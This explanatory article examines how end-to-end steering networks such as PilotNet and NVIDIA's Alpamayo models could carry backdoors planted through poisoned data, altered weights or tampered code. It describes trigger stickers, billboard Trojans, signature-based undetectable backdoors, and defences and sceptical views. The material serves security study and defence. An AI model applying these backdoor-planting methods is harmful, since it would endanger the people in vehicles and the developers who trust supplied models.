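# Security of steering networks built from untrusted models and datasets

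## How steering networks are built from outside models and data

An end-to-end steering network is a neural network that maps camera images, sometimes together with the car's speed and route, to a steering command or a short path for the car to follow. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. In older self-driving systems, engineers write separate programs to find the lane, plan a path along it and turn the wheel. An end-to-end network replaces these programs with a single function whose rules nobody writes by hand.

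A developer can download driving recordings and pretrained weights, the numbers that define a network someone else has already trained. The developer can then fine-tune that network, which means training all or part of it further on new data. This saves money, but it gives the outside suppliers of the data and weights some influence over how the car steers. A malicious supplier could use that influence to plant a behaviour that ordinary tests do not reveal.

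### PilotNet, the simplest case

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), by Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA, described a network that steers a car from a single front-facing camera. They called the system DAVE-2. It is now better known as PilotNet, a name that appears in a follow-up paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017).

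The team recorded video of about 72 hours of human driving, mostly in central New Jersey, along with the driver's steering. Each training example pairs one image with one number, 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius in metres of the curve the car is driving. They used 1/*r* because *r* is infinite on a straight road, while 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. A gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 200 metres has a value of 0.005.

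The network has nine layers. The first rescales the pixel values and stays fixed during training. The next five are convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. The first three convolutional layers use 5×5 filters and move them two positions at a time, which roughly halves the height and width of the picture at each step. The last two use 3×3 filters. Three fully connected layers then combine the results into a single output, the network's estimate of 1/*r*. The network has about 250,000 weights.

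Training adjusts those weights to minimise the mean squared error

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_w(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ the command that goes with it and $f_w(x_i)$ the command that the network computes with weights $w$. If the driver's value was 0.005 and the network's is 0.003, that image adds 0.000004 to the sum. A procedure called backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to the error and shifts it slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

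Human drivers mostly stay near the middle of the lane, so a network trained only on their driving gets no examples of how to return to it, and the car slowly drifts off the road. Bojarski and colleagues therefore added images that show the car shifted or rotated, some from two side cameras and others from software that distorts the picture. For these images, they replaced the driver's command with one that would bring the car back within two seconds, so software generated some of the steering labels even in this very simple system.

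Suppose the finished network drives at 20 metres per second towards that 200-metre bend. When a camera image arrives, the early layers respond to the edges of the road. The team found a clear road outline in the first two layers, although nobody had labelled a road for the network. The last layer outputs roughly 0.005. To follow that curve, a car with 2.8 metres between its axles turns its front wheels by about 0.8 degrees. The next image arrives one thirtieth of a second later, when the car has travelled about 70 centimetres, and the computation starts again.

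On a straight road at the same speed, holding an output as small as 0.005 for two seconds moves the car about four metres sideways, more than the width of a typical lane.

NVIDIA collected its own data to train PilotNet, but other developers could soon use public data instead. In 2016 Udacity, an online education company, published recordings from its own car for a public contest in predicting steering angles. The dataset pairs each camera image with a steering angle, and researchers who study attacks on steering networks have often used it since. A network trained on it learns to steer from drives that the network's developer never witnessed.

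### From a steering angle to a path

NVIDIA later stopped using a single steering value as the network's output. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a steering angle does not uniquely determine the path of a real car, so the car may not stay centred in its lane. The newer PilotNet outputs a trajectory, a series of points ahead of the car, and an independent controller steers the car along it. Engineers can then use the same network in different vehicles and more easily combine the trajectory with maps or a separate obstacle detector.

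The change also meant that human labelers, rather than the driver, defined good driving. The network was first trained to follow the path the human driver had taken, but this target, combined with the artificially shifted images, led to poor driving on real roads. The team then switched the target to the centre line of the lane, which labelers marked on the recordings.

Many current systems keep the path and the controller but put a far larger network in front of them. This network, a vision-language-action model, takes images and text and outputs actions, in this case a driving path. Its main part is usually a vision-language model, which has already been trained on many images and texts. The developer attaches a smaller part that produces the path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo family is built this way. The model card (the page of technical details that accompanies a download) for the first version,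 NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 8.2 billion weights for the vision-language part and 2.3 billion for the part that generates paths. Together, the two parts are about 40,000 times the size of PilotNet.

Alpamayo 1 takes four recent frames from each of four cameras, a record of the car's own motion and a text command. It outputs 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds, along with a written explanation of the manoeuvre. Internally, it represents the path as a sequence of accelerations and curvatures. PilotNet also produced curvature (1/*r*), so the steering output has changed less than the size of the network suggests.

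### Alpamayo as a product that others build on

NVIDIA launched Alpamayo 1 in January 2026, a month after posting the weights under an earlier name. At the launch, NVIDIA (2026) presented it as a teacher rather than a model to run in a car. Developers would fine-tune it and then distill it, which means training a smaller network to imitate it. NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion weights, in August. According to its model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), its uses include path prediction, answering questions about a scene and automatic labelling, and developers must do further testing of their own before deployment. NVIDIA measured its memory use at about 72 gigabytes on a data-centre processor.

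NVIDIA first released the Alpamayo family for research only, and the old model card for Alpamayo 1 still carries non-commercial wording. NVIDIA has since placed all the models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation that allows fine-tuning, modification and commercial redistribution. Companies do not need further permission from NVIDIA to sell cars that run a distilled model.

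In November 2026 NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion weights that can run in the vehicle itself rather than in the cloud. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) reports a delay of 160 to 190 milliseconds between image and path on the company's in-car computer. On 3 December NVIDIA (2026) released a variant for humanoid robots and other machines, which also predicts waypoints and leaves the movement to a separate controller.

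One buyer, the Swedish autonomous-truck maker Einride, plans to train Alpamayo further on its own freight data, distill it, and run the result in "shadow mode", where the model computes paths on a moving truck but does not control it (Einride, 2026). A live road evaluation is due in the second half of 2027. Downloads of the Alpamayo family had passed 600,000 by August 2026, though NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, an overview of the product, warns against treating downloads as a count of cars on the road.

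Such a buyer can inspect the open weights, but not most of what shaped them. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) points out that NVIDIA released neither the 80,000 hours of driving behind Alpamayo 1 nor the training recipe. NVIDIA did publish 1,727 hours of driving from 25 countries, equal to about 2 percent of the training total, and describes the open data as a subset of what it used to train and evaluate the model. For Alpamayo 2 Super, the training total rises to roughly 115,000 hours. The open dataset also has a stricter licence than the weights. It expires 12 months after download and forbids passing the data on, so an outside auditor would probably have to get a separate copy from NVIDIA.

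The Alpamayo 1 model card lists 700,000 written explanations in the training data, while NVIDIA's August overview gives 3 million for the same model. The difference most likely comes from different versions or ways of counting, and nothing in these documents suggests that anyone planted anything in Alpamayo. But a buyer could not reconstruct exactly what went into the model from what NVIDIA has published.

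Buyers have alternatives, such as the driving network of 68 million weights that KE:SAI released with its data, code and training recipe. It trains in under a day on one machine with eight data-centre processors, and scores above Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in NVIDIA's simulator. A developer can rebuild the network and inspect everything used to make it, although the driving data still comes from someone else.

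### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples to alter what a network learns. It can make the network worse at everything, but a developer would notice that. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present and is therefore harder to notice. The trigger can be an object, a pattern or an event, such as a particular sticker on a road sign.

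In symbols, let $f$ be the network that honest training would have produced, $f'$ the network with the backdoor, and $T(x)$ the image $x$ with the trigger added. The attacker wants

$$f'(x)\approx f(x)\quad\text{for ordinary images } x,\qquad f'(T(x))\approx y^{*}$$

where $y^{*}$ is a steering command of the attacker's choice.

Poisoning the training data is one way to make PilotNet steer wrongly when it sees the sticker. An attacker adds the sticker to a few thousand images of straight road and changes their labels from 0 to 0.005. The squared error doesn't account for whether a label is correct, and the sticker and the false label always occur together, so the network can lower its error by learning to connect them. Nothing pushes it away from normal driving on images without the sticker.

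### Where outsiders enter

An attacker can interfere as early as the raw driving data. Whoever records or hosts it can edit the images, place a real object at the roadside during recording, or leave out certain situations so that the network handles them badly. Such tampering is hard to find because the datasets are so large. Seventy-two hours of video sampled at ten images a second, the rate PilotNet's team used, comes to about 2.6 million images before any selection, and Alpamayo 1 was trained on more than a billion.

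A supplier of labels can corrupt training data without altering the images. For example, a labeler who marks the centre of the lane could shift the line half a metre to the right whenever a certain sign is in view. Models now do part of this work. Alpamayo 2 Super can label a developer's own recordings, and its companion model, AlpaJudge, scores written explanations, helps select training examples and supplies the rewards in a later stage of training. A company that collects all its own driving data may therefore still train on labels or scores from outside people or models.

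Many developers also start from a pretrained image encoder, the part of a network that turns pixels into a compact list of features. A malicious supplier could train the encoder so that any image containing the trigger produces the features of a different scene, such as a road that bends left. Even if the developer then trains the steering layers on clean data, those layers will respond to the false features as they would to a real bend. In Alpamayo 1, the vision-language part, which includes the image processing, holds nearly four fifths of the weights.

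The supplier of a complete driving model controls every part of it, including the choice of training data and any direct edits to the weights after training. The supplier may not be the original maker, because a permissive licence lets anyone publish an altered copy on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the weights. NVIDIA warns customers not to confuse third-party copies with its official ones. If the buyer uses the model as a teacher, its outputs become the training labels for the smaller network in the car. Experiments are needed to determine whether a backdoor survives that step.

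Finally, an attacker could tamper with the code that loads and runs the model. NVIDIA distributes Alpamayo's weights through Hugging Face and the code that loads them through GitHub, which gives an attacker two places to target. The packaged software also resizes and rescales the camera images before the network receives them. Changing a few lines of this software could alter the network's input images or its output path, and inspecting the weights would not reveal the change.

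### What a backdoor is not

Steering networks also make many mistakes that nobody planted. When Bojarski and colleagues gave their network a picture of a forest with no road, its first two layers produced mostly noise. The network would still have output a steering value, because this type of network always outputs a number. Ordinary errors like this come from gaps in the data and occur at some rate in normal driving, so more testing tends to uncover more of them. An attacker who plants a backdoor, however, can choose a trigger that testers are very unlikely to encounter and decide when to put it on a road.

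Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as a developer opens the file, and security firms have found malware of this kind in public repositories. It attacks the developer's computer, and a scanner can look for it. A backdoor is different because it consists of ordinary weights. Alpamayo's weights come in the safetensors format, which stores numbers and no executable code. This prevents that kind of malware but doesn't affect how the car will steer.

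### Tests and guarantees

Developers test steering networks in two ways. An open-loop test runs the network on recorded images and scores its outputs against the human driver's steering. In a closed-loop test, each output affects the next camera image, so small errors can build up, as they do on a road.

PilotNet's team built a simple closed-loop simulator out of recorded video. It shifted each frame to match the position that the network's earlier commands would have led to, and it counted an intervention whenever the simulated car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane. Each intervention cost six seconds:

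$$\text{autonomy}=\left(1-\frac{\text{interventions}\times 6\text{ s}}{\text{elapsed time}}\right)\times 100$$

Ten interventions in ten minutes thus give 90 percent. In road tests, the car steered itself about 98 percent of the time on a typical drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also covered ten miles of a busy New Jersey highway without intervention.

The two kinds of test can give different pictures of the same models. Between Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, NVIDIA reports that the open-loop error fell by a quarter, from 1.22 to 0.916 metres, while the closed-loop score nearly doubled, from 0.73 to 1.37. (The figures for Alpamayo 1 may come from a different set of test samples, so the size of the open-loop gain is uncertain.)

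Neither kind of test amounts to a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every case within stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must always or never do, for example that the car never leaves its lane while the road ahead is clear. If $X$ is the set of all images the car might meet and $S(x)$ the set of safe commands for image $x$, the proof would have to show that

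$$f_w(x)\in S(x)\quad\text{for every } x\in X.$$

Training gives no such guarantee. It lowers the average error over $N$ recorded examples, and that average can be tiny no matter what the function does on images outside the recordings. Nobody has managed to define in terms of pixels which images belong to $X$ or what counts as a clear road, either. Bojarski and colleagues listed methods to verify robustness as future work, and ten years later no steering network of this kind has been proven to drive safely on open roads.

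People who accept all of this still disagree about what a developer should do. Some argue that no number of good test results can rule out a hidden behaviour, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Sceptics answer that the practical threat is small, since anyone who wants to harm a car or its passengers has cheaper and more reliable means. Others would use only models and data with sound provenance, a record of where they came from and what was done to them. A more hopeful group believes that a developer can inspect and clean an untrusted model before use. Some theorists prefer to limit the damage in advance with a poisoning certificate, a proved bound on how far a stated amount of poisoning can change a trained model or its outputs. Many safety engineers would leave the network untrusted and make the car safe with a runtime guard, a separate component that checks or overrides the network's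 commands while the car drives.

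## The view that good test results cannot rule out a hidden behaviour

A longer test tends to uncover more of a steering network's ordinary faults, but it may still not include the trigger for a backdoor. People who hold this view conclude that even a good score on a long test cannot justify accepting a model from an untrusted supplier.

### A billboard in a driving simulator

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) was the founding demonstration of hidden behaviour in a driving network. It describes a hypothetical company that publishes a self-driving network. An attacker downloads the network, alters it so that the car makes a U-turn whenever a special sign is at the roadside, and publishes the altered copy. The team then built a milder version of this attack.

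The team started from a published seven-layer network that steers a car around a virtual track in Udacity's driving simulator. The network turns each view of the track into a wheel position between −1 and 1. They had its weights but none of its training data, whereas earlier attacks had relied on controlling the original training.

The attack works because some units in a trained network respond strongly to particular patterns. Liu and colleagues designed a trigger image that strongly activated a chosen unit, then retrained the later layers so that this activation turned the wheel to the right. To preserve normal driving, they also trained on artificial inputs derived from the network itself, in place of the missing data. In their conference slides, they reported times totalling less than two hours for the driving network, on a laptop without a graphics processor.

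The team put the trigger image on billboards beside the track. On ordinary test data, the altered network had an error of 0.018, the same as the original network's. With a billboard in sight, the error rose to 0.393, and the simulated car turned right and drove off the track.

It isn't entirely clear how the team calculated these figures, which the paper calls a sum of squared errors. If they are averages per frame, a typical miss was about 0.13 without the billboard and 0.63 with it, on a scale where 1 is the wheel turned as far as it goes. A miss of 0.63 is large for a network that the team trained to turn "slightly" right. But however one reads the figures, the original and altered networks tie on ordinary data, and that is the result that matters to a buyer who has only a test score.

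This result comes from one small network in one simulator, so it is weak evidence about real cars but much better evidence about tests. A single pair of networks with equal scores and different behaviour is enough to show that the score does not distinguish them.

An attacker can even make the score go up. Liu and colleagues altered two public image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one of a fixed set of labels, and also trained them on the public images that they later used for testing. One of them gained 2.7 percentage points over the original and reached 71.0 percent. A buyer who picked the copy with the best benchmark score would have picked the one with the backdoor. (The team did not try this with the driving network.)

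### What an average can hide

Suppose that both of the driving figures are averages per frame and that the trigger appears in a fraction $p$ of the test frames. The mean error over the whole test is then

$$(1-p)\times 0.018+p\times 0.393=0.018+0.375\,p.$$

If one frame in a thousand shows the billboard, the mean error is 0.018375, about 2 percent higher than without it. Few testers would investigate such a small increase. The billboard would have to appear in about one frame in 21 to double the mean error.

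A careful tester would look beyond the average by sorting the frames by error, which would bring the billboard frames to the top. In a closed-loop test, the tester would easily notice the car leaving the track. Both methods work well if the billboard appears somewhere in the test, but the attacker chooses the trigger, so $p$ may be exactly zero. The formula then gives 0.018 however long the testing lasts.

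The usual statistics of rare failures don't help either. If a tester checks $n$ independent frames and finds no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence. A million clean frames, roughly nine hours of video at 30 frames a second, would put the rate below three in a million. Neighbouring video frames are far from independent, so the real bound is weaker. The bound also assumes that conditions on the road will resemble those in the test. That may be close enough to true for ordinary faults, but an attacker can deliberately change the conditions, for example by putting up a billboard after testing.

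### A hundred altered weights

Two years later, in *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Costales, Mao and colleagues (2020) planted a backdoor in a network that steers from photographs of real roads. The network was a larger variant of PilotNet, with about 2.1 million weights, and the images came from Udacity's public driving dataset. The backdoor was meant to make the network output a right turn of 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees, whenever a trigger pattern of 64 pixels appeared in the upper left corner of the 100×100 image.

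An output counted as accurate if it came within 30 degrees of the correct angle. The original network was accurate on 98.05 percent of ordinary images. After the team changed ten neighbouring weights in each of the ten layers, about 100 in total, that figure rose slightly to 98.62 percent. On images with the trigger, the share of outputs within 30 degrees of the attacker's target rose from 33 percent to 99.73 percent. When the team changed up to 1,000 weights per layer, it got similar results with only one percent of the training images.

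The 30-degree tolerance is so generous that a network that missed every angle by 29 degrees would get a perfect score, so the experiment doesn't really establish that normal steering stayed intact. Extra training alone could explain the small rise in accuracy, because the original network also improved when the team trained it further on clean images. The test was also open-loop, so no real or simulated car followed the commands.

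Costales and colleagues were also studying a different attacker, one who has already broken into the computer that runs the network, has administrator rights, and overwrites the weights in memory while the program is running. Their attack involves no supplier, but a malicious supplier could put the same altered weights in a file and ship it. The experiment therefore bears on how few weights a backdoor needs, but it isn't an example of a poisoned download.

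A tester cannot realistically try every possible trigger. Even if the tester knew that the trigger was 64 black or white pixels in one corner, there would be $2^{64}$ patterns to try, or about 18 billion billion. A computer that ran the network a million times a second would need nearly 600,000 years. Finding the trigger is often easier than trying every pattern, because trained networks tend to respond a little to patterns that resemble it. Several detection tools work by following those partial responses towards the real trigger. A backdoor with no partial responses would be much harder to find.

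### A trigger that no amount of querying finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build such a backdoor with a digital signature scheme, which software companies use to prove that an update is genuine. The company uses a private key to compute a signature for any message. The signature is a string of bits that is valid only for that message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing a valid one without the private key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures.

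In the backdoor, the message is the camera image. Let $h$ be an honest network with outputs between −1 and 1. Divide its input into the bulk of the image $w$, a single bit $y$ and a string of bits $\sigma$. The backdoored network is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^{y} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the Udacity simulator's scale, an output of 1 or −1 turns the wheel fully to one side. The attacker chooses the side with the bit $y$.

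The change to the image can be tiny. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. PilotNet receives 39,600 numbers per image (66 by 200 pixels with three colour values each), so a signature and the extra bit would use about 1.3 percent of them. If the attacker stores each bit in the last binary digit of a colour value, no value changes by more than one step and nobody would see the difference.

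The backdoored network and the honest one give the same output on every image that lacks a valid signature. A tester who has the network but not the private key would therefore have to forge a signature to see any difference. Recorded images, simulator runs and road tests are all ways of submitting images, so the chance that any of them will expose the backdoor is too small to matter. The tester also can't use partial responses to work towards a valid signature, because a nearly correct signature is invalid and produces no response. Even a tester who reads the network's code and finds the public key can't produce an image that triggers the backdoor.

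The proof assumes that unforgeable signatures exist, which is true if there are one-way functions, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. The result also covers only testers whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length, because a tester with unlimited time could try every signature. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote the proof for a network that outputs any number from −1 to 1, so it applies to steering commands. The same switch could also replace a whole driving path.

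However, this trigger would not work on a billboard. The signature depends on exact pixel values, and changes in light and distance, as well as the resizing of the image inside the car, would change their last digits. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a damaged copy, could make the trigger tolerate some noise, but they don't show that a signature could still work after being captured by a real camera. The attacker would probably have to edit the digital image inside the car, and an attacker who can do that can often change the steering command directly.

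The theorem shows that a supplier willing to use cryptography could build a network that scores well on any feasible number of test images and still has a backdoor that works on every image. It is stronger evidence about the limits of testing than about which attacks are likely.

### When the buyer can read every weight

A buyer who downloads open weights, such as Alpamayo's, can inspect the network as well as run it, and may notice the signature backdoor because part of the network checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this part, but they did show that it can be a neural network about four layers deep, so adding it alongside PilotNet's nine layers would not make the network deeper.

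They also proved a stronger result that covers far fewer networks. In these networks, no efficient examiner can find the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. The main case is random Fourier features, a method in which the developer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output layer. The first layer computes values of the form $\cos(2\pi(g\cdot x+b))$, where $x$ is the input and $g$ and $b$ are random.

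The attacker follows the training method faithfully but cheats on the random draw. The weights $g$ come from a distribution that contains a secret direction, and telling it apart from honest randomness is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe even quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Adding the secret key to an input shifts every $g\cdot x$ by roughly half a cycle. Since

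$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(t+\tfrac12)\bigr)=-\cos(2\pi t),$$

every feature changes sign, and so does the classifier's answer. If the network steered instead of classifying, the same shift would presumably turn a right-hand command into a left-hand one and leave a command of zero alone, but the theorem is about classifiers.

This proof depends on knowing the distribution of honest weights. For random Fourier features, the method prescribes that distribution. It is also known in the second case that Goldwasser and colleagues cover, a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In PilotNet, however, training changes the weights in every layer after the rescaling step, and nobody can write down the distribution that honest training would produce. The claim that tampered weights are indistinguishable from honest ones therefore has no precise meaning for PilotNet.

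Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction with ordinary numerical software and found no detectable difference from clean models. But it is less useful to an attacker than the signature version, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can obtain the key by subtracting one from the other. An outsider may not need the key, since Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an efficient attacker without it can find misleading inputs stronger than those the backdoor provides.

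### Whether later proofs reach steering

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the full-weights result to other kinds of networks, trained by any method, provided that the developer scrambles the finished network before release. The scrambling uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that preserves what a program does while making its workings unreadable. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and the technique is far too slow for practical use. A supplier who shipped a steering network in this form would also stand out, because Alpamayo and similar models come as plain weights.

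*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses networks much closer to those people actually download. The method takes a pretrained image classifier, adds random noise to some of the weights in its final layers, and hides in that noise a faint pattern that carries the backdoor. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis, the problem of spotting a few coordinates that vary together in noisy data. Researchers believe this is infeasible when the pattern is faint enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93 percent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a buyer who could compare the network with the original might well notice the drop.

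Because the honest weights are unknown, the proof uses as its clean comparison a copy of the classifier that has the noise but not the pattern. This copy counts as clean because it gives every image the same label as the original. For the labels to match, the winning label's score must exceed the runner-up's by a margin larger than any change the noise can make to that margin.

A steering network outputs a number, so it has no runner-up class. Noise in the weights will usually change that number a little on every image, so the noisy copy no longer computes the same function. One could try to repair the proof by allowing a tolerance, for example 0.0001 in PilotNet's curvature value, but would then have to show that the noise stays within the tolerance on every possible image and that the backdoor still pushes the command well outside it. Choudhary and colleagues do not prove either claim.

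*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another extension to modern classifiers. The backdoor's undetectability applies to the change in the weights, not to the trigger that the attacker adds to an image. The same triggers also misled the unaltered classifiers, but less reliably, so the backdoor mostly let an attacker exploit an existing weakness more consistently.

Only Bogdanov and colleagues' result covers deep networks with real-valued outputs. Their backdoor is also undetectable in a stricter sense, since even an examiner with all the weights and unlimited computing power can do only slightly better than guessing. However, the construction requires conditions that ordinary steering networks don't meet. The first layer must compress the image using random weights that training doesn't change, and the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between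 their inputs by more than a limited factor.

More importantly, the backdoor is poorly suited to crashing a car. It lets the attacker take any input and find a different one that produces almost the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose the output. In the basic construction, with whole-number pixel values, the two images differ by one step of brightness at each pixel, and a good steering network should give nearly the same command for both anyway. A variant that made the network treat a blocked road like a clear one might do more damage, but the theorem doesn't provide one.

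For continuous steering, the proofs support a narrower claim than the papers' titles might suggest. They show that a supplier can hide a backdoor from anyone who only runs the network, if the attacker can later control exact pixel values. Nobody has proved that a supplier can hide a command-changing backdoor in an ordinary trained steering network from a buyer who studies all the weights. Such a backdoor may well exist, and the lack of a proof is not evidence that inspection works.

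### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. They also suggested a defence that doesn't depend on detecting the backdoor. The user adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and averages the outputs. This works for outputs between −1 and 1, so it could apply to steering, but the noise has to be larger than the trigger, and noise large enough to hide a billboard would also hide much of the road.

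Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, went further and proved that a buyer can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without ever learning whether there was one. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input, so that $f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$ when there is no constant term. Instead of asking the suspect model about $x$, which the attacker may have prepared, the buyer asks about randomly chosen inputs and combines the answers. If the model is right on most inputs, those answers are probably right, and the attacker's special input never reaches the model. (The actual method takes more care, so that each random input looks like ordinary data.)

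The proofs apply when the correct output is close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. They allow real-valued outputs, so continuous steering commands would be acceptable in principle. But adding two photographs of roads does not produce a photograph of a road whose correct steering angle is the sum of the angles for the other two, as linearity would require. No one has shown that a usable polynomial gives the right angle from raw pixels either.

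## The view that the practical threat is small

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier could plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing would detect. Sceptics accept the proof but doubt that many people would use such a backdoor. They argue that attackers have easier options and that many published poisoning attacks fail under realistic conditions.

### How real attackers behave

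The sceptics' best-known argument comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). A gradient here is a list of numbers measuring how much a tiny change in each pixel would change a network's output. An attacker who has the weights can use it to find the small changes that mislead the network most. Many research papers describe such attacks, and the team looked for signs that anyone uses them outside research.

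They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then studied a commercial detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that imitate a real company to steal passwords. The detector uses image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms. In July 2022 it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the most popular targets. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. Attackers had blurred the logo on 23 of these pages, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. These crude methods don't require gradients, but they were enough to make the detector's results uncertain.

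The team could not rule out that some attackers had used gradients, because it couldn't tell from a finished page how the page was made. In slides for a 2023 conference, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that detects intruders in computer networks, still cites the 2022 paper for the lack of real cases but adds no new search.

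Phishing is only a rough guide to attacks on cars. A phisher can put up thousands of pages and quickly learn which ones get through, while the supplier of a driving model may get one chance. The study also looked at altered inputs, not backdoors. The economic principle that attackers choose the easiest method that works still applies to cars.

Research papers often measure the effort behind an attack badly. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that 27 percent did not mention economics at all. Others counted only computing time or the number of times the attacker had to query the model. In a 2021 contest to get past seven phishing detectors, a pair of scientists won with 320 queries but finished on the last day of the six-week competition. Someone working alone needed 608 queries but finished on day 12. A count of queries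 alone would rank the pair's attack as the easier one. Liu and colleagues needed two hours of laptop time to plant their billboard backdoor, but that figure likewise leaves out the skill and planning involved and the work of getting a carmaker to use the result.

### The price of a planted steering behaviour

Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to weigh an attack's cost against its benefit to the attacker, and the likely damage against the cost of a defence. They also stress that a trained model is one part of a larger system, and that an attacker has to get past the other parts too.

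For a steering backdoor, at least four things have to go right. A developer must choose the attacker's model or data. The backdoor must survive the developer's own training, since NVIDIA expects its customers to fine-tune and distill Alpamayo before they use it in a car. The trigger must work through a camera on a real road, and no other part of the car may override the command. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the attack as a whole works with probability

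$$p=p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4.$$

If each of the four chances is one half, $p$ is one in 16. If each is one tenth, $p$ is one in 10,000. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why sceptics are unimpressed by an experiment that starts with the backdoored network already in the car. An attacker who wants to hurt the people in one particular car also has an easier method, which is to ram it.

Ramming a car is no substitute for a backdoor if the attacker wants to harm many cars, because a backdoor in a popular model could end up in every vehicle that developers build from it. Apruzzese and colleagues propose a scheme in which an unlikely attack that would do great damage counts as a mild risk, and whether to defend against it depends largely on how much the defence costs. They also accept that nobody can rule out powerful future attackers who take an interest in the models themselves.

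The evidence so far favours the sceptics. Neither their papers nor the reports on the 2026 repository incidents describe a confirmed case of a backdoored driving model in use.

### Attacks that depend on laboratory conditions

In a 2020 survey of 28 organisations, companies said they feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the published attacks justified that fear.

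The team studied attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker can change some of the training images but does not control the training itself. Some of these attacks plant a backdoor triggered by a small patch. Others have no trigger and aim to make the classifier mislabel one particular image. When the team recreated the original experiments, four well-known attacks succeeded between 69 and 92 percent of the time.

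The researchers then changed one condition at a time. When they switched to a more common training procedure and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as most developers do, the success rate of one attack fell from 92 to 51 percent, and that of another from 88 to 19 percent. The success rate of a backdoor attack fell from 69 to 18 percent on a more widely used type of network. When the researchers mirrored the image that the attacker wanted the classifier to mislabel, the success rate of the first attack fell from 92 to 7 percent. A car's camera captures the same object from constantly changing angles and distances, so an attack that fails on a mirror image is unlikely to work on a road.

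Schwarzschild and colleagues also built a standard test that runs every attack under the same conditions. In one version, the developer starts from a clean pretrained network and trains a new final layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other, the developer trains a whole network from scratch on a training set that includes 500 poisoned images. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent.

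| Attack | Uses a trigger | New final layer, attacker has the pretrained network | New final layer, attacker has a different network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | No | 22 | 7 | 1.3 |
| Convex Polytope | No | 33 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Bullseye Polytope | No | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 |
| Witches' Brew | No | not tested | not tested | 26 |
| Clean Label Backdoor | Yes | 5 | 6.5 | 1 |
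| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Yes | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The two backdoor attacks never worked more than 10 percent of the time. The success of even Witches' Brew, the strongest attack on networks trained from scratch, depended heavily on which network the developer chose. In the results that Schwarzschild and colleagues published with their code, it worked 45 percent of the time on one type of network and 8 percent on another.

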